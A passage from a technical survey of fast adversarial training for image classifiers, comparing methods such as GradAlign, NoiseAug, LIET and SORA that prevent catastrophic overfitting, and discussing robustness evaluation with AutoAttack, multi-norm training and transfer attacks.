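$$L(\theta,x+\delta,y)+\lambda\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

Here δ is an ordinary FGSM perturbation, η is random noise and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

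The penalty takes a lot of computation because lowering it requires computing how each weight affects the angle between two pixel gradients, which are themselves computed by backpropagation. For a toy loss of (θx)², the pixel gradient is 2θ²x, and training requires the derivative of that with respect to θ, which is 4θx. In a deep network, this means running backpropagation a second time, through both the forward pass and the first backward pass, a technique called double backpropagation.

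Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that training with GradAlign took three times as long as FGSM training, which can cancel all the time saved by avoiding multi-step training. In You and Lee's *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2025), a GradAlign run on CIFAR-10 took 3.02 hours, longer than the 2.34 hours for multi-step PGD-10.

With the penalty, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse on CIFAR-10 even at budgets of 24/255 and 32/255, and clean accuracy matched that of PGD-10 training. Adding the penalty to PGD-2 training also prevented a collapse at 16/255. Other groups later got worse results. On PathMNIST, Teymourian and colleagues tried five values of λ at 8/255, and the best gave 8.7% accuracy under a PGD-10 attack.

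### Does the gradient penalty do the work?

Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, took GradAlign apart to see which piece mattered. First they stopped comparing gradients and compared the network's outputs instead. Write z(x) for the scores that the network gives to image x. Their LogitAlign loss is

$$L(\theta,x+\delta_1,y)+\mathrm{KL}\big(z(x+\delta_1),\ z(x+\eta+\delta_2)\big)$$

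where δ₁ is the FGSM perturbation of the clean image, δ₂ that of a noisy copy, and KL measures how far apart the two sets of predicted probabilities are. There is no gradient inside the loss, so ordinary backpropagation is enough. Training took about half as long as with GradAlign, and the network was slightly more robust.

NoiseAug drops the comparison too and trains only on the attacked noisy copy. This also prevented the collapse. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, the network had 59.2% clean accuracy and 29.4% under PGD-50, while plain FGSM training gave 0.0%. The method adds one line of code and practically no computation.

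NoiseAug takes a step of 1.25ε from the noisy image and clips that step to ε, so every pixel moves exactly ε from its noisy value. This is the same method as N-FGSM, except perhaps for the amount of noise. One group arrived at it by strengthening FGSM-RS and the other by simplifying GradAlign.

Niu and colleagues also tested whether other ways of varying the images would prevent the collapse. Blanking out a square of each image, blending two images, and pasting part of one into another all left robust accuracy at 0.0%. The noise seems to help because it keeps the loss surface closer to linear around each image, which GradAlign takes a lot of extra computation to enforce.

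ELLE, a penalty from 2024, encourages linearity more directly. It picks two random points near an image and a third on the line between them, then penalises the squared difference between the loss at the third point and the value found by linear interpolation between the losses at the first two. This takes three forward passes and no double backpropagation. In tests by Teymourian and colleagues, ELLE reached 45.1% accuracy under PGD-10 on CIFAR-10 and 44.2% on PathMNIST. The penalty's strength was tuned separately for each dataset, and the best setting for PathMNIST was 16 times as strong as the one for CIFAR-10.

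### An upper bound in place of the loss

You and Lee keep whatever attack the trainer already uses and change only what the network minimises. The usual loss is a convex function of the scores, and its curvature with respect to them is never more than ½. It follows that

$$L(z')\ \le\ L(z)+(z'-z)\cdot(q-y)+\tfrac14\|z'-z\|_2^2$$

where z and z′ are the scores for the clean and the attacked image, q is the vector of predicted probabilities for the clean image, and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. They train on the right-hand side. Its first term is the clean loss, the second estimates how much the attack raises it, and the third penalises any change in the scores.

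If a two-class model gives scores of 2 and 0 on the clean image and 1 and 1 after the attack, the true loss on the attacked image is 0.69. The bound is 0.13 + 0.24 + 0.50 = 0.87. Most of the excess comes from the third term, which penalizes any change in the scores, whether or not it is harmful.

The bound holds for the perturbation that the attack found. It says nothing about worse ones that the attack missed, so it can't rescue a training run whose attack has stopped working. The results at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 fit this:

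| Training | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Clean, with the bound | Under AutoAttack, with the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 76.0% | 41.4% | 73.0% | 42.8% |
| FGSM-RS | 84.3% | 43.3% | 71.1% | 38.5% |
| N-FGSM | 81.2% | 45.2% | 80.8% | 47.0% |
| GradAlign | 82.9% | 45.8% | 79.8% | 47.3% |
| PGD-10 | 81.5% | 48.3% | 80.2% | 49.9% |

The bound adds one to two points of robust accuracy to four of the methods but makes FGSM-RS clearly worse. You and Lee attribute this to the poor perturbations of FGSM-RS, since smoothing the loss around them doesn't help. A simpler explanation may be that the bound made the collapse happen earlier. They kept the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy from each run, and the FGSM-RS checkpoint's clean accuracy of 71% is what Wong and colleagues got when they stopped training just before a collapse.

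Keeping the best checkpoint also means the table doesn't show whether the other runs collapsed later. You and Lee trained only at 8/255. The extra computation takes only 0.1 to 0.3 hours per run, although that nearly doubles the time for free training. They also tried gradually replacing the bound with the ordinary loss during training, which preserved some clean accuracy but lost part of the gain.

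### Starting from a remembered perturbation

A single step gets further if it starts from a good place. FGSM-PGI, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2022, stores the perturbation of every training image and starts the next epoch's attack from it, much as ATTA does. In its basic form, the perturbation in epoch t is

$$\delta_t=\mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta_{t-1}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,\,x+\delta_{t-1},\,y))\big)$$

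and the loss gains a penalty on the squared distance between the network's outputs at the old perturbation and at the new one. The attack has already computed the first of these outputs, so the method still needs only two passes.

It does need memory. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, or about 0.6 gigabytes at four bytes per value. ImageNet images at the usual 224 by 224 pixels would take about 770 gigabytes.

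FGSM-UAP, from 2024, replaces this store with a small number of universal perturbations. Each image's single step starts from one of them:

$$\delta=\mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big(u+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,\,x+u,\,y))\big)$$

where u is the shared pattern. So the shared pattern of universal adversarial training becomes the starting point of a per-image attack, and the network learns to resist per-image perturbations after all. A pattern that works on most images has a better claim to be a useful start than the one free training carries over, which suits only one image. The shared patterns also take up almost no memory. The price is computation, since each update takes about as much as three passes.

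Both methods do well at 8/255 with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. At 16/255, both collapse.

### LIET: taking the label out of the perturbation

Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) showed this through tests in *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination*. Building on the idea of label leaking, they found that after a collapse some of the leaked information transfers between images, so a perturbation computed on one image gives away the label on another.

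This suggests a way to isolate it. A plain grey image contains no object, so the perturbation that FGSM computes for it and a given class should consist mostly of what the network associates with that label. LIET uses these patterns as starting points:

1. For each class c, run FGSM on a uniform grey image as if c were its correct label, and keep the result as that class's pattern.
2. For each training image, add or subtract the pattern of its own class, with equal probability.
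3. Compute the sign of the gradient at this shifted image and multiply it by ε.
4. Add the result to the original image, not to the shifted one, and train on it.
5. Add a penalty on the difference between the predictions for the clean and the attacked image.

On CIFAR-10, the trainer refreshes the ten patterns every ten batches, which adds almost no training time. It also replaces a random part of each pattern with noise so that the network can't adapt to it. The penalty in step 5 also requires the clean image's scores, and a full run took about a third longer than FGSM-RS.

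Pan, Tang and colleagues compared the remedies over 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, with three runs each:

| Training | Minutes | AutoAttack at 8/255 | Clean at 16/255 | AutoAttack at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 74 | 42.8% | 66.2% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 74 | 48.0% | 63.1% | 22.5% |
| GradAlign | 229 | 48.0% | 46.9% | 15.4% |
| FGSM-PGI | 100 | 49.7% | 88.1% | 0.1% |
| FGSM-UAP | 109 | 49.4% | 88.1% | 0.0% |
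| LIET | 101 | 50.0% | 52.7% | 25.2% |
| PGD-10 with weight averaging | 358 | 50.3% | 71.1% | 25.1% |

FGSM-PGI and FGSM-UAP have high clean accuracy at 16/255, which is the usual sign of a collapsed network. In a single run with a wide 28-layer network on CIFAR-100, FGSM-PGI also failed at the smaller budget of 8/255, ending with 1.5% accuracy under AutoAttack.

GradAlign failed in a different way at 16/255. Its clean accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 26 points, which is what two runs at about 65% and one at 10% would produce. A network that gives every image the same label scores 10% on CIFAR-10, so the penalty probably dominated training in one of the three runs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not have this problem at 16/255, but they trained for 30 epochs.

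LIET is the only single-step method here that matches multi-step training at 16/255, and none of its reported results shows a collapse, but it loses 18 points of clean accuracy. In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say that such losses are typical of methods built for robustness and grow with the perturbation budget.

It's also unclear how much of LIET's success at 16/255 comes from removing label information. At that budget, Pan, Tang and colleagues left out the clipping, as N-FGSM does, and replaced anywhere from none to all of each class pattern with noise of up to 2ε, so on average half of the starting point was N-FGSM's noise. N-FGSM alone came within three points of LIET's robust accuracy, had ten points more clean accuracy, and took less time.

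### SORA: a step size from free curvature

All these methods use a step size fixed in advance. If the loss peaks at a shorter distance from the image, the step overshoots the peak. SORA instead estimates where the peak is.

Let g be the pixel gradient that the attack computes and p its sign. The slope of the loss in the direction of p is then the sum of the absolute values in g, written ‖g‖₁. The training pass then provides a second pixel gradient, g′, at the altered image, where the slope is p·g′. If the slope falls at a steady rate, as it does on a quadratic curve, the loss peaks where the slope reaches zero:

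$$\alpha^*=\frac{\alpha}{1-\dfrac{p\cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}}$$

If a step of 6 halves the slope, the peak is at 12. If the slope is now equally steep downhill, the peak was at 3. If the slope hasn't fallen, there is no peak ahead and the step can be as long as the trainer allows.

This is second-order information, since it describes how the gradient changes, and it normally takes a lot of extra computation to obtain. SORA gets it from two gradients that single-step training already computes. But g′ is available only after the attack on its own batch is over, so SORA uses it for the next batch, with a delay like the one in free training.

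In practice, Teymourian and colleagues replace α in the numerator with a constant of 0.02, about 5/255, and the ratio with its running average over batches. They limit α* to 2ε. When ε is 8/255, α* reaches this limit if the slope keeps at least 68% of its value over the step. SORA starts from the same random noise as FGSM-RS, then draws a separate step size for each pixel value at random between zero and α*. SORA doesn't clip the result to the budget either.

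On CIFAR-10 the step stayed at its limit for nearly the whole of training. The curvature estimate was therefore idle, and SORA amounted to another way of adding noise. The results are accordingly close to those of N-FGSM:

| Budget | N-FGSM, clean | N-FGSM, PGD-10 | SORA, clean | SORA, PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 87.4% | 66.4% | 87.9% | 66.9% |
| 8/255 | 79.1% | 48.7% | 79.9% | 48.6% |
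| 12/255 | 69.4% | 37.5% | 72.2% | 37.3% |
| 16/255 | 61.2% | 29.2% | 67.7% | 27.1% |

Neither method collapsed. At 16/255, SORA's robust accuracy is two points lower and its clean accuracy is six and a half points higher, a trade many people would accept.

The estimate matters on harder images. On PathMNIST at 8/255, where SORA kept changing its step, it reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 35.5% under AutoAttack, against 1.9% for N-FGSM. Without the estimate, SORA's accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45.6% to 17.2%. Giving all pixels the same step instead of random ones made almost no difference (45.4%). That result is somewhat at odds with the explanation of Teymourian and colleagues, who attribute much of the collapse to perturbations that vary too little in size. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SORA led N-FGSM by three points under AutoAttack and eight on clean images.

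Teymourian and colleagues stress that SORA works everywhere with one set of settings. This matters for a fast method, because a trainer who needs ten attempts to find good settings might as well have used PGD. But they chose two of SORA's three settings on PathMNIST, where accuracy is sensitive to the choice. With a numerator of 0.05 instead of 0.02, accuracy under PGD-10 was 19.9%. They also searched for settings for the rival methods, and N-FGSM reached at most 37.1%, so SORA still leads, but by less than the headline comparison suggests.

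Teymourian and colleagues also use the cosine similarity between the two gradients, g and g′, as an early warning of collapse. They call this measure PertAlign. In one FGSM run, it began to drop around batch 3,775, some 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD visibly diverged. Any single-step method could monitor PertAlign to switch to a stronger attack in time.

### Resetting the weights to their average

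Pan lets the collapse begin and then undoes it by going back to the averaged weights, which stay robust for longer:

1. After every weight update, move the average w̄ slightly towards the current weights w, using w̄ ← 0.9995 w̄ + 0.0005 w.
2. After every epoch, measure the accuracy of the current weights under PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images.
3. If it is more than 8 points below the best value so far, replace w with w̄ and carry on training.
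4. Wait at least three epochs between resets, and make no more than five in all.

The average reflects roughly the last 2,000 updates, or about five epochs, which is much longer than the steep part of a collapse. A prompt reset therefore happens before the collapse has had much effect on the average.

The threshold of 8 points leaves little margin on either side. Accuracy never dipped more than 6.5 points below its best in healthy runs, and it dipped by at least 9.6 in the first bad epoch of every collapse. Pan repeated one training run with the same random numbers to compare thresholds of 8 and 10. With a threshold of 8, the reset came in the first bad epoch, and the network finished at 50.6% under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10, it came an epoch later, when the average was already contaminated, and the network finished at 7.9%.

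The reset is free if the trainer already keeps an average and checks robustness every epoch. The method that Pan combines it with is not. Its loss is

$$L(z)+\frac{\gamma}{B}\,\|Z-Z'\|_*+m\,\|z-z'\|_2^2$$

where Z and Z′ collect the clean and attacked scores of a whole batch of B images, and the starred norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, measures the size of their difference across the batch. Each update takes three forward passes. A run lasted 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 for the strongest two-pass methods and about two hours for multi-step training.

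Without resets, this method collapsed in two of four runs on CIFAR-10. With resets enabled, all four runs ended between 50.2% and 50.6% under AutoAttack, but resets took place in only one of them. The other run that had collapsed before finished without a reset. Its earlier collapse was of a kind that PGD-10 on the held-out images doesn't detect, so a reset couldn't have caught it. Pan notes that small changes to the code alter the random numbers and therefore which runs collapse, which is probably why this run didn't collapse this time. Pan also calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The pair of runs with different thresholds and a run that Pan reset at epoch 18 regardless of its accuracy, which finished at 50.0%, are better evidence that resets work.

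The final runs on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet needed no resets, but their robust accuracy depended on the loss. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack was 11.2% with γ = 4, the value used for CIFAR-10, and 27.2% with γ = 1.25 and a larger m.

Resetting doesn't help plain FGSM training, where the averaged weights drift along with the current ones. Without a limit, the rule triggered 68 resets in 100 epochs. With the limit, the network reached 38.3% under AutoAttack, about the same as the averaged weights without resets. Pan also tried a two-pass version of the coupled loss that takes less compute, with strong penalties, and all three runs ended below 8%. All of these experiments used a perturbation budget of 8/255, so nobody has shown that a reset helps at the larger budgets where FGSM-PGI and FGSM-UAP collapse.

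## How much of the protection survives stronger and different attacks?

Stronger attacks of the same kind lower robust accuracy by three to five points for both low-compute and multi-step methods. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, AutoAttack lowers the accuracy of a free-trained network from the 46.2% first reported to 41.5%. Other kinds of attack lower accuracy much more. If the attacker can choose among six types of change that training never covered, such as artificial fog or snow, the accuracy of a network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations can drop to 19%.

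### Why PGD with a fixed step overstates robustness

Most early tests of cheap training used PGD with a fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, argue that both choices can make a network look more robust than it is.

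A large fixed step can jump over peaks in the loss, as FGSM does, and a small one can get stuck on a peak that isn't the highest. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps with seven step sizes between ε/100 and 2ε. The loss tended to level off too low with every size, and the best size differed between networks. PGD-1000 may find few adversarial examples that PGD-50 misses, so the number of steps is a poor guide to an attack's strength.

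The problem with cross-entropy shows up in its gradient. If z are the network's scores, p the probabilities it computes from them and y the correct class, then

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{j\neq y}p_j\,\nabla_x\,(z_j-z_y)$$

When the network is very confident, the probabilities of all the wrong classes are close to zero, and so is the gradient. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so a small gradient is a problem only if the computer rounds it to exactly zero. Zero has no sign, so the pixel then doesn't change.

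Suppose a network gives an image scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. Multiplying every score by the same constant never changes a prediction, so it can't make the network more or less robust:

| Scores | Probability of a wrong class | Cross-entropy | Logit-ratio loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.33 | 0.41 | −0.5 |
| 20, 10, 0 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | −0.5 |
| 400, 200, 0 | about 10⁻⁸⁷, stored as 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

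The smallest positive number that graphics cards usually work with is about 10⁻⁴⁵. In the last row, the gradient of the cross-entropy therefore rounds to zero for every pixel, and PGD does nothing, even though the network is just as easy to fool as before. The last column shows a loss that avoids the problem.

This happens with real networks. One defence published in 2019 had 81.3% clean accuracy, and an attack on its cross-entropy loss lowered this only to 79.7%, while AutoAttack lowered it to 40.2%. Croce and Hein found that the gradient was zero for nearly every pixel value, and that dividing the scores by a constant made ordinary PGD far more effective.

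### The four parts of AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. The user doesn't tune anything.

Two of the four use Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with a step of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole budget, and mixes a quarter of the previous move into each new one. In a run of 100 steps, it reviews its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size at a review in either of two cases:

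1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review raised the loss.
2. The best loss so far hasn't improved since the last review, and the step size didn't change at that review.

After halving the step size, the attack returns to the best perturbation found so far and searches from there, so it explores at first and makes small corrections by the end.

The first part of AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy for 100 steps. The second replaces the cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio, or logit-ratio loss:

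$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. The numerator is the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class, and the loss is positive only when the network misclassifies the image. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change the loss, because the numerator and denominator grow or shrink equally. AutoAttack uses a targeted form with a slightly different denominator. It makes nine runs, each pushing the image towards a different one of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes.

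The third part, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, rather than the one that gives the highest loss within a budget. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat, moves the image towards it, and repeats. It also tries nine target classes. The attack succeeds on an image if the perturbation it finds fits within the budget.

The fourth part, Square Attack, randomly changes square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help the attack, using up to 5,000 queries to the network. It uses no gradients, so it can still work against defences that disrupt them. FAB left one such defence at its clean accuracy of 79.3%, but Square Attack lowered it to 20.4%.

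Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published defences. For all but one, it measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten points. For the exception, its result was within 0.03 points of that from an attack with 180 restarts.

The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. On 43 networks with ℓ∞ defences, the most reliable fixed-step PGD left an average accuracy of 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.5% with the logit-ratio loss. Auto-PGD, which adapts its step size, left 54.0% and 48.5%, respectively.

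### The cheap methods tested again

The 49 networks included three from cheap training methods. The next table compares them with three multi-step networks, all on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255:

| Training | Clean | First reported | Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | AutoAttack | Reported minus AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 86.1% | 46.2% | 43.7% | 41.5% | 4.7 |
| YOPO | 87.2% | 48.0% | 46.2% | 44.8% | 3.2 |
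| FGSM-RS | 83.3% | 46.1% | 45.9% | 43.2% | 2.9 |
| Multi-step, Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.0% | 3.0 |
| Multi-step, Engstrom and colleagues | 87.0% | 53.3% | 51.7% | 49.3% | 4.0 |
| Multi-step with early stopping, Rice and colleagues | 85.3% | 58% | 57.0% | 53.4% | 4.6 |

Low-compute and multi-step training were overrated by similar amounts, 2.9 to 4.7 points and 3.0 to 4.6 points respectively. The last column is only a rough measure, however, because the reported figures come from attacks of different strengths. Wong and colleagues had tested FGSM-RS against an attack with 50 steps and ten restarts, which probably explains why Auto-PGD on the same loss found almost no additional errors.

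Comparing Auto-PGD on cross-entropy with the whole of AutoAttack is fairer, because every network was tested against both. The gap is 1.3 to 2.7 points for the low-compute methods and 0.7 to 3.6 for the multi-step ones, so the ranges overlap here too.

Free training still does worst. In the original tests it matched the multi-step network of Mądry and colleagues, but under AutoAttack it is 2.6 points behind. It also falls behind FGSM-RS, even though the free-trained network was a wide 34-layer network and the FGSM-RS network had only 18 layers. Its clean accuracy, however, is nearly three points higher than that of FGSM-RS.

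Most of the improvement over cross-entropy came from aiming at each wrong class in turn. Without targets, Auto-PGD on the logit-ratio loss left the free-trained network with 44.6% accuracy, making it weaker than the attack on cross-entropy. With nine targets it left 41.6%. YOPO, FGSM-RS and the network of Mądry and colleagues show the same pattern. The earlier attacks had pushed each image in too few directions, and the networks don't seem to have been masking their gradients. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, also suggests they weren't, since on its own it left all four networks with 52% to 55%, far more than the attacks that use gradients.

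The agreement is weaker on MNIST. With a budget of 0.3, AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of the FGSM-RS network from 88.8% to 82.9%, but that of the multi-step network of Mądry and colleagues only from 89.6% to 88.5%. Square Attack caused most of the drop for FGSM-RS, which suggests that the network's gradients were somewhat misleading. This comparison covers only one network for each method.

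A fourth fast method, bilateral adversarial training, did much worse. Its paper presented it as a step towards fast training of more robust networks and reported robust accuracies of 58.6% and 66.9% for two CIFAR-10 networks. AutoAttack reduced these to 29.4% and 26.9%. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy left both at about the reported level, so testing with that loss alone would have seemed to confirm the claim. The results for free training, YOPO and FGSM-RS therefore don't show that a new fast method will hold up. Testing with the full AutoAttack matters most for single-step methods, because a network can collapse in a way that a ten-step attack doesn't reveal.

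### What AutoAttack doesn't settle

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test. It reduced the accuracy of the network that disrupted gradients to 18.5%. When they gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts, the network's accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0%.

AutoAttack also runs the same attacks on every network, whereas a real attacker can study one defence and design an attack for it. This probably matters less for the methods here than for many others, because a free-trained network differs from an ordinary one only in its weights. It doesn't clean up its input or add randomness, so an attacker has no extra component to work around. But an adapted attack could still use a better loss or better starting points.

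Later attack ensembles give some idea of how much AutoAttack misses. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) introduced AutoAE, a method that starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds whichever attack and number of steps fools the most additional images per step. They built the ensembles on two fairly weak defences and tested them on 45 leading ones. For 29 of these, they found a lower accuracy than anyone had before, although for CIFAR-10 networks with ℓ∞ defences the difference was usually below 0.1 points.

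Of the five ImageNet networks, the single-step one from Wong and colleagues lost the most accuracy. At ε = 4/255, it fell from 26.2% under AutoAttack to 24.8%, while the other four lost 0.2 to 0.6 points. Wong and colleagues had originally measured about 30%. On all 50,000 test images, the single-step network scored 24.4%, just below a network that had scored nearly a point lower than it under AutoAttack. AutoAttack may therefore slightly overestimate the robustness of single-step networks, but one network is weak evidence, and a multi-step CIFAR-10 network with an ℓ2 defence lost 3.3 points in the same study.

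Liu and colleagues also built an ensemble of attacks specifically for the leading CIFAR-10 defence and report that it cut accuracy from 66.5% to 46.3%. This is hard to believe, because the ensemble consists of four standard attacks, two of them close relatives of AutoAttack's own parts, and only divides the steps between them differently. Until someone repeats the result, it would be unwise to assume that other networks have a weakness of that size.

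*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) provides a more thorough check, using attacks that search for the smallest perturbation that fools the network on each image. One run gives robust accuracy at every perturbation budget, while AutoAttack gives it at only one. For each network, the paper combines the best results from a large pool of attacks and scores each attack by how close it comes to them. A score of 100% means that the attack matched the combined results.

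Scionis and colleagues tested AutoAttack on 13 networks they had not used to build their ensembles, and it scored between 98.3% and 99.7% under the ℓ∞ norm. The new ensemble did at least as well on ten of them, but there was little room for improvement. AutoAttack scored 98.5% on the single-step ImageNet network and 99.6% on the multi-step one from Engstrom and colleagues. The lower score on the single-step network fits Liu and colleagues' result, though AutoAttack scored as low on several other ImageNet networks. Scionis and colleagues had to estimate AutoAttack's curve from ten budgets, which may explain some of the shortfall.

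Their stronger objection is to testing at a single budget. Some networks lose accuracy slowly as the budget grows and others quickly, so their ranking can change. Varying the ℓ∞ budget moved all ten ImageNet networks by at least two places. Someone choosing between two low-compute methods that differ by a point at 8/255 should check whether the order holds at the budget they care about.

Despite these limits, AutoAttack remains the usual reference, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) says it is widely considered the most reliable benchmark.

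### Other norms

All the attacks so far stay within the ℓ∞ budget used to train the network. Other budgets limit the ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ0 norm of the changes. The ℓ1 norm adds up their sizes, the ℓ2 norm is their Euclidean length, and the ℓ0 norm counts how many values or pixels change.

With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, common budgets for CIFAR-10 are 12 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞. An ℓ1 budget of 12 lets the attacker switch 12 of an image's 3,072 values from one extreme to the other. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows a change of 127 steps (on the 0 to 255 scale) in a single value, or about 2 steps in every value. ℓ∞ training changes each value by at most 8 steps, so it doesn't expose the network to large changes concentrated in a few values.

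In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) tested wide 28-layer CIFAR-10 networks against six attacks that none of the networks had trained on: ℓ0 changes, fog, snow, wavy Gabor patterns, elastic distortion and JPEG-style changes. They also tested the networks on natural corruptions, such as blur, which no attacker has optimised.

| Training | Natural corruptions | Average over the six attacks | All six at once |
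|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 only | 78.2% | 46.9% | 12.8% |
| ℓ2 only | 77.2% | 47.5% | 16.2% |
| ℓ∞ only | 73.4% | 46.2% | 19.1% |
| Worst of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 71.0% | 49.6% | 24.4% |
| RAMP | 75.5% | 50.9% | 26.1% |

The last column counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. The ℓ∞-trained network does best of the three trained on a single norm, but it still gets four images in five wrong if the attacker can pick the method. Its lowest scores on individual attacks were 32.9% under snow and 33.4% under the JPEG-style attack. Some protection carries over, since a network designed to withstand natural corruptions scored 0% in the last column despite 91.1% in the first.

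The last two rows train on several norms together. The target there is union accuracy, the share of images that survive the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks alike, which can never exceed the lowest of the three separate accuracies. Jiang and Singh compare several ways to train for it with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack for the test:

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
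| One of the three norms at random | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% |
| ℓ1 or ℓ∞ at random | 82.2% | 42.7% | 67.5% | 53.6% | 42.4% |
| Average of the three | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% |
| Worst of the three | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| RAMP | 81.2% | 46.0% | 65.8% | 48.3% | 44.6% |

Training the same type of network on ℓ∞ alone gave 84.2% clean accuracy and 47.4% under the ℓ∞ attack. Covering all three norms with RAMP lowered clean accuracy by about three points and ℓ∞ robustness by about one and a half, which seems worthwhile for anyone who expects varied attacks.

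Finding the worst of three norms means running three attacks on each image, which multiplies the most compute-intensive part of adversarial training. Choosing a norm at random requires only one attack, so it takes about as much compute as training on a single norm, but union accuracy is two to four points lower than when training on the worst of the three.

RAMP's training time falls between those of the other two. It attacks each image under the two norms that conflict most, here ℓ1 and ℓ∞, and trains on whichever example has the higher loss. If the network still classifies the ℓ∞ example correctly, a penalty pulls its prediction for the ℓ1 example towards the same answer, so that learning one defence doesn't erase the other. RAMP also runs an epoch of ordinary training alongside each adversarial epoch and mixes in the ordinary weight changes that point in a similar direction to the adversarial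 ones. The ordinary epoch adds 6 seconds to the 78 seconds of adversarial training.

An existing ℓ∞-trained network can also serve as a starting point. Jiang and Singh gave a 50-layer ImageNet network of this kind one more epoch of training and reached a union accuracy of 20.9%, with 25.1% under the ℓ∞ attack and 55.6% on clean images. The initial training of their networks took a lot of computation, but the procedure doesn't require this, so it might also suit a free-trained network.

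How well these shortcuts work depends on the attack budgets. When Jiang and Singh tripled the ℓ2 budget to 1.5, the method that trains only on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ fell to a union accuracy of 25.5%, because it was now most vulnerable to ℓ2 attacks. RAMP, which used a different pair of norms, reached 37.1%.

Later work has pushed union accuracy somewhat further. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on weight statistics to RAMP's framework and reports the best union accuracy so far for two sets of budgets. Papers define "union" differently, though, so their figures aren't always comparable. *Generalist++* (2025) averages the accuracies under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. A network with accuracies of 45% and 67% would score 56% by that definition, but its true union accuracy could be no higher than 45%.

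All of these methods build their training examples with several gradient steps. Free training and FGSM-RS train on the same kind of ℓ∞ perturbation as standard multi-step training, and the resulting models are usually slightly less robust to it, so there is little reason to expect them to be more robust to perturbations in other norms.

### Hardened networks as a source of attacks

Adversarial training generally protects against attackers who lack access to a network's weights. In *RobustBlack* (2024), Square Attack, the strongest black-box attack tested, succeeded 79.0% of the time against an undefended network and 16.1% of the time against one with simple adversarial training. An attacker without the weights can also compute adversarial examples on another network, the source, and hope that they fool the target. The protection is weaker when the source is itself a hardened network.

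Shafahi and colleagues noticed this in their work on universal adversarial training. They computed PGD-20 examples on each of five CIFAR-10 networks and tried them on the other four. The figures are the target's accuracy, so a low number means a successful attack:

| Source's training | Ordinary target | FGSM target | R-FGSM target | PGD-7 target | Universal target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 53.9% | 71.5% | 84.1% | 90.0% |
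| FGSM | 34.1% | – | 16.0% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| R-FGSM | 64.9% | 14.1% | – | 86.3% | 91.0% |
| PGD-7 | 77.4% | 69.6% | 71.7% | – | 70.4% |
| Universal | 22.0% | 22.7% | 20.3% | 76.3% | – |

Examples from the universally trained network left the other four networks with an average accuracy of 35.4%, compared with 72.3% for examples from the PGD-trained one. These averages cover slightly different targets, and on the three they share, the gap is even larger, at 21.7% versus 72.9%. Shafahi and colleagues point out that an attacker could deliberately use universal training to build a better source network. This would take little compute, because universal training needs only one or two passes per weight update.

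The PGD-trained target was still fairly robust. Attacks from the universal source model lowered its accuracy by about 11 points from its clean accuracy, whereas attacks using the target's own weights would have lowered it by more than 40.

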